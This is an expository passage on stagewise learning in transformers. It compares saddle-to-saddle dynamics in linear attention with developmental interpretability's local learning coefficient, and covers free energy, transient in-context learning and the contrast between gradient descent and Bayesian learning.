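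In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) found clear stages when they trained a one-block transformer with softmax attention to predict the next token of a random sequence. In the main example, each token depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four, and each group has its own rule and a different amount of influence. The rules are the same in every sequence, so the network stores them in its weights and the task does not involve in-context learning.

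The network learned the groups in order of influence, but its heads did not grow one at a time. At first, all three attended mainly to the most influential group. Later, one head moved to the second group while the other two stayed on the first, and by the end each head attended to a different group. While one head was moving, the other heads' value weights changed to cancel the errors it introduced.

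The softmax probably explains this difference. A linear head with near-zero keys and queries outputs almost nothing, but a softmax head with near-zero scores still averages over all the tokens it can attend to. Its value weights therefore get a gradient immediately, and this gradient is nearly the same for every head. The heads change together at first and diverge only when small differences between them have grown. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the heads exactly equal, the network learned the first pattern and then stopped. This fits a proof in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues that two units with equal weights stay equal under gradient flow.

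The stages also remained when Yüksel and colleagues replaced the keys and queries of each head with one merged matrix. This differs from the result for merged linear attention because the stages depend on whether a single head can solve the task. Merging the matrices makes that possible in linear regression but not in this task, which needs three attention patterns while each head here can hold only one. When all three groups had equal influence, the three stages became two, as the network learned one pattern first and then the other two together. The amount of data also mattered. With 600 training sequences, the network attended mostly to the first two groups and little to the third.

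The choice of optimizer should affect how long the plateaus last more than whether they occur. The duration formulas describe gradient flow, where weights move slowly when the gradient is small. Adam, a standard optimizer for transformers, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so weights near a saddle can move much faster than the formulas predict. Yüksel and colleagues report that when they changed the optimizer, their attention heads still went through the same sequence, from one shared pattern to separate ones.

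## How do these stages compare with those that developmental interpretability measures?

Zhang and colleagues can derive the stages of linear attention because its equations are simple enough to analyze. For a full transformer, researchers have to look for stages in measurements made during training. Developmental interpretability uses such measurements to study how structure forms inside a network as it learns. It draws on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights produce the same function. The main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is near a given setting of the weights. The landscape is degenerate where some changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

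### The LLC and the free energy

Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks toward zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^LLC

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If a network has two weights a and b and its loss is a² + b², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so the LLC is 1. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½ to the LLC, a direction in which it rises with the fourth power contributes ¼, and a flat direction contributes nothing. Steepness makes no difference, so a² and 100a² have the same LLC. Without any degeneracy, the LLC is half the number of weights, which is why researchers often treat it as an effective parameter count. A solution with a low LLC is simple in this sense.

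Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the weights of interest, they run gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the starting weights)

where n is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampler favors low loss. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared such estimates with exact values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. They had no exact values for deep nonlinear networks to compare with.

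The LLC matters in singular learning theory because of what it does to a Bayesian learner. Such a learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, the posterior, and updates it as data come in. The posterior concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F ≈ nL + LLC × log n

where L is the loss at the region's minimum. Suppose that one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With fewer than about 20,000 examples, the first region has the lower free energy because it is simpler. With more examples, the small difference in loss outweighs the difference in LLC, and the posterior shifts to the second region.

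### Stages in a regression transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages. They trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, with a new task vector for every sequence. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' main simulations, the inputs had equal variance in all directions, the y values included noise with a variance of 0.125, and the transformer had to predict after every example. They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it was nearly flat when plotted against the logarithm of training time. This gave five stages.

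During the first 1,000 steps, the predictions shrank toward 0, the best answer for a model that ignores the examples. Between 1,000 and 40,000 steps, the transformer learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose. The LLC then fell over the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000. Performance kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many weights in the final normalization layer, which rescales the network's internal values, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, because the output no longer depended on many of the other weights. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

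The same five stages appeared, with very little variation, in all five runs with different random seeds. Only the first two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, and only one is visible in measures of the landscape's curvature. The LLC therefore detects something repeatable that simpler measurements do not. Where the boundaries fall still depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the measurements and the threshold for calling the curve flat. Hoogland and colleagues show only that degeneracy and development change at about the same time, and they leave to future work whether degeneracy drives development, as their title states.

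They also applied the method to a language model of about 3 million parameters. The model's first four stages coincided with learning which token tends to follow the current one, then learning common short sequences, and then forming induction heads in two steps.

In linear attention, a loss plateau is a long period when the loss barely changes before a transition. An LLC plateau in developmental interpretability, by contrast, is the boundary between two periods of change, and it can be as brief as the moment when a rising LLC starts to fall.

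Allowing for this, the first two stages of the transformer resemble the training of linear attention on inputs of equal variance. The transformer starts from ordinary random weights and needs 1,000 steps to reach the solution that always outputs 0, which is where linear attention with small weights begins. Both then learn to do regression. Unequal eigenvalues cannot cause the transformer's stages, because its input covariance has equal eigenvalues. Unequal starting weights could still make the heads grow one after another, as in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, but Hoogland and colleagues identify only one stage in which in-context learning improves.

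The stages with a falling LLC have no counterpart in linear attention, which stops changing once it reaches the global minimum. Linear attention also never handles large inputs well. If we double every input in a prompt, the correct answer doubles, but the output of linear attention becomes eight times as large. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the theory of deep linear networks doesn't account for a falling LLC either, since these networks learn increasingly complex approximations of the data.

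### Learning to generalize, then specializing

Transformers sometimes acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training continues. Aaditya Singh, the second author of the linear attention paper, reported this with other colleagues in 2023, and several groups have since reproduced it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied a version in regression and proposed an explanation based on the LLC.

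They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 noisy examples with 8 input dimensions. Each network had a fixed set of M task vectors, and every training sequence used one of them. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further network got a fresh task vector for every sequence. There are two natural ways to solve this task. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, works for any task vector and is the best possible method when they are all fresh. The other method stores the M training vectors in the weights and uses the examples to work out which of them is in use. It has a lower loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones. (It combines in-weight and in-context learning, because it needs both the stored vectors and the examples.)

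The networks with M up to 128 ended up close to the memorizing method, those with M of 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and the two with M = 182 and M = 256 ended up between the methods. For M from 16 to 128, the loss on new task vectors first fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose again as the networks specialized to the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the predictions of all the networks throughout training. The analysis used no information about the two methods, but it found a component that corresponds to the difference between them. In this analysis, the paths of the networks with M from 16 to 128 bent toward ridge regression before turning away.

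Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free-energy formula. When M is small, memorizing has a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so the network should go straight to it. For intermediate M, memorizing still has the lower loss, but storing more vectors gives it the higher LLC, so the formula predicts ridge regression at first and memorizing later. When M is large, the losses differ so little that the switch should come very late.

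The measurements mostly fit the explanation. The loss gap between the two methods shrinks as M grows, and the LLC of the memorizing networks rises with M and passes that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour begins. But the LLCs were estimated for fully trained networks. The value for ridge regression comes from networks that stayed at that method, and a network that only passes through it could have a different LLC. The estimates for memorizing networks also stopped rising above M = 32, although the explanation implies a further increase. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may approximate the memorizing method incompletely.

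The formula also predicts that, for any finite M, the posterior will shift to memorizing given enough data, because memorizing has a slightly lower loss. But in the experiments, networks above the threshold never switched from ridge regression to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons for this mismatch, including too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

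In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) propose limited capacity as the explanation for a related task. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from K fixed Markov chains, which are random processes where the next symbol depends only on the current one, and found two thresholds in K. Below the first, the circuit for memorizing the chains forms before the circuit for the general solution can. Between the first and the second, K₂, the network generalizes and later memorizes. The general solution lasts longer as K approaches K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)². Above K₂, it appears to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve the chains. Limited capacity therefore accounts for a permanent general solution, which the two leading terms of the free energy can't do. Whether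 the same limit explains the regression results is an open question.

None of this can happen in the main model of Zhang and colleagues, because each training sequence has a fresh task vector, so there is no fixed set of tasks for the model to specialize to. Their mixed runs are closer to having such a set, since some sequences share a fixed vector, but Zhang and colleagues don't analyze those runs with the LLC.

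### The LLC at a saddle

Hoogland and colleagues connect the two lines of work. They cite deep linear networks as the case where theory already explains learning in stages, and they suggest that degeneracy could help extend this understanding to transformers. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the LLC or singular learning theory in their main text.

The LLC is undefined at a saddle, which is one obstacle to combining the two. Some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume V(ε) doesn't shrink to zero with ε. Most points on a training path are not minima either. Hoogland and colleagues still get stable estimates throughout training if they pull the sampler back strongly enough toward its starting point, and they describe the reason as an open problem.

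Furman and Lau avoid the obstacle by changing the data. At each point in training, they replace the correct answers with the network's own current outputs, which makes its current weights a global minimum. They used this method on deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs. Their experiment builds on *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, in which Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that such networks move through saddles of increasing rank when the starting weights are small. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. This is the most direct evidence that LLC measurements can detect saddle-to-saddle stages, though Furman and Lau note that these stages are already visible in the loss.

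However, the estimate may not be following the exact LLC. If the hidden layers have more than ten units, the exact formula that Furman and Lau use as their benchmark gives an LLC of 12.5 at every rank, or ½ for each of the 25 entries of the matrix the network represents. In networks that wide, the rise in the estimate probably reflects how flat the loss is across the small region the sampler explores, whereas the exact LLC describes only the limit as ε goes to zero.

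We can do the same calculation for merged attention, since it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. With D = 4 and eight heads, it has 136 weights. At the saddle at zero, the relabeled task is to always output 0. The layer does this whenever its eight value weights are zero, whatever its other weights are, and the exact formula gives an LLC of 4. At the global minimum, all 16 entries of the combined matrix A have to be right, and the LLC is 8, so the LLC doubles across the single drop in the loss. With 16 or more heads, though, the loss still drops once but the LLC is 8 at both points, so a stage in the loss doesn't have to be a stage in the LLC.

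These values are half the number of independent conditions that the weights must meet. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that this holds for all deep linear networks, but that for other models half the number of conditions is only an upper limit. So deep linear networks don't show the full range of possible degeneracy, and results about their LLC may not carry over to transformers.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian learning

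Both theories describe learning as a progression from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, and they tend to agree on the order. Linear attention learns the component with the largest eigenvalue first. The free-energy formula would also favor that component, because learning any single component adds the same amount to the LLC and this one lowers the loss the most. The learning order is therefore weak evidence for one theory over the other.

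The two accounts differ on what determines when transitions happen. In the Bayesian account, a transition happens when there is enough data to justify a more complex solution. Zhang and colleagues analyze the loss averaged over all possible sequences, which corresponds to unlimited data. A Bayesian learner would then go straight to the global minimum, but linear attention still has plateaus. Their length depends on the starting weights, which are not part of a Bayesian posterior. Changing the initialization scale while keeping the data fixed could help show which account fits the stages of a given transformer.

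Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of data. If the resulting noise acted like the noise in a Bayesian sampler, the two accounts might be reconciled. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, give reasons to doubt that it does. The standard argument that stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in the loss landscape, and that the loss is not degenerate, but neural networks violate these assumptions. Stochastic gradient descent can also get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

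In their simulations of deep linear networks, the noise slowed learning but did not change the stages or their order. Without label noise, the noise from the batches faded as the network finished learning each mode, and training ended at the same solution as gradient flow. With label noise, the final strength of each mode was distributed around that solution approximately as in a Bayesian posterior. The stages therefore come from gradient flow, even where the end of training looks Bayesian.

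Researchers in developmental interpretability acknowledge most of this. Hoogland and colleagues call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy, and Carroll and colleagues write that a still unknown principle, in which loss and the LLC both play a leading role, governs training by gradient descent. Their main evidence that the analogy is useful comes from a 2023 study of small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) by Zhongtian Chen and others. Both Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent switched abruptly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly when they did. Furman and Lau add that the LLC is a property of the loss landscape and is meaningful without Bayesian statistics. That supports using it to detect stages, but predicting when stages begin or end requires a theory of how gradient descent moves through the landscape.
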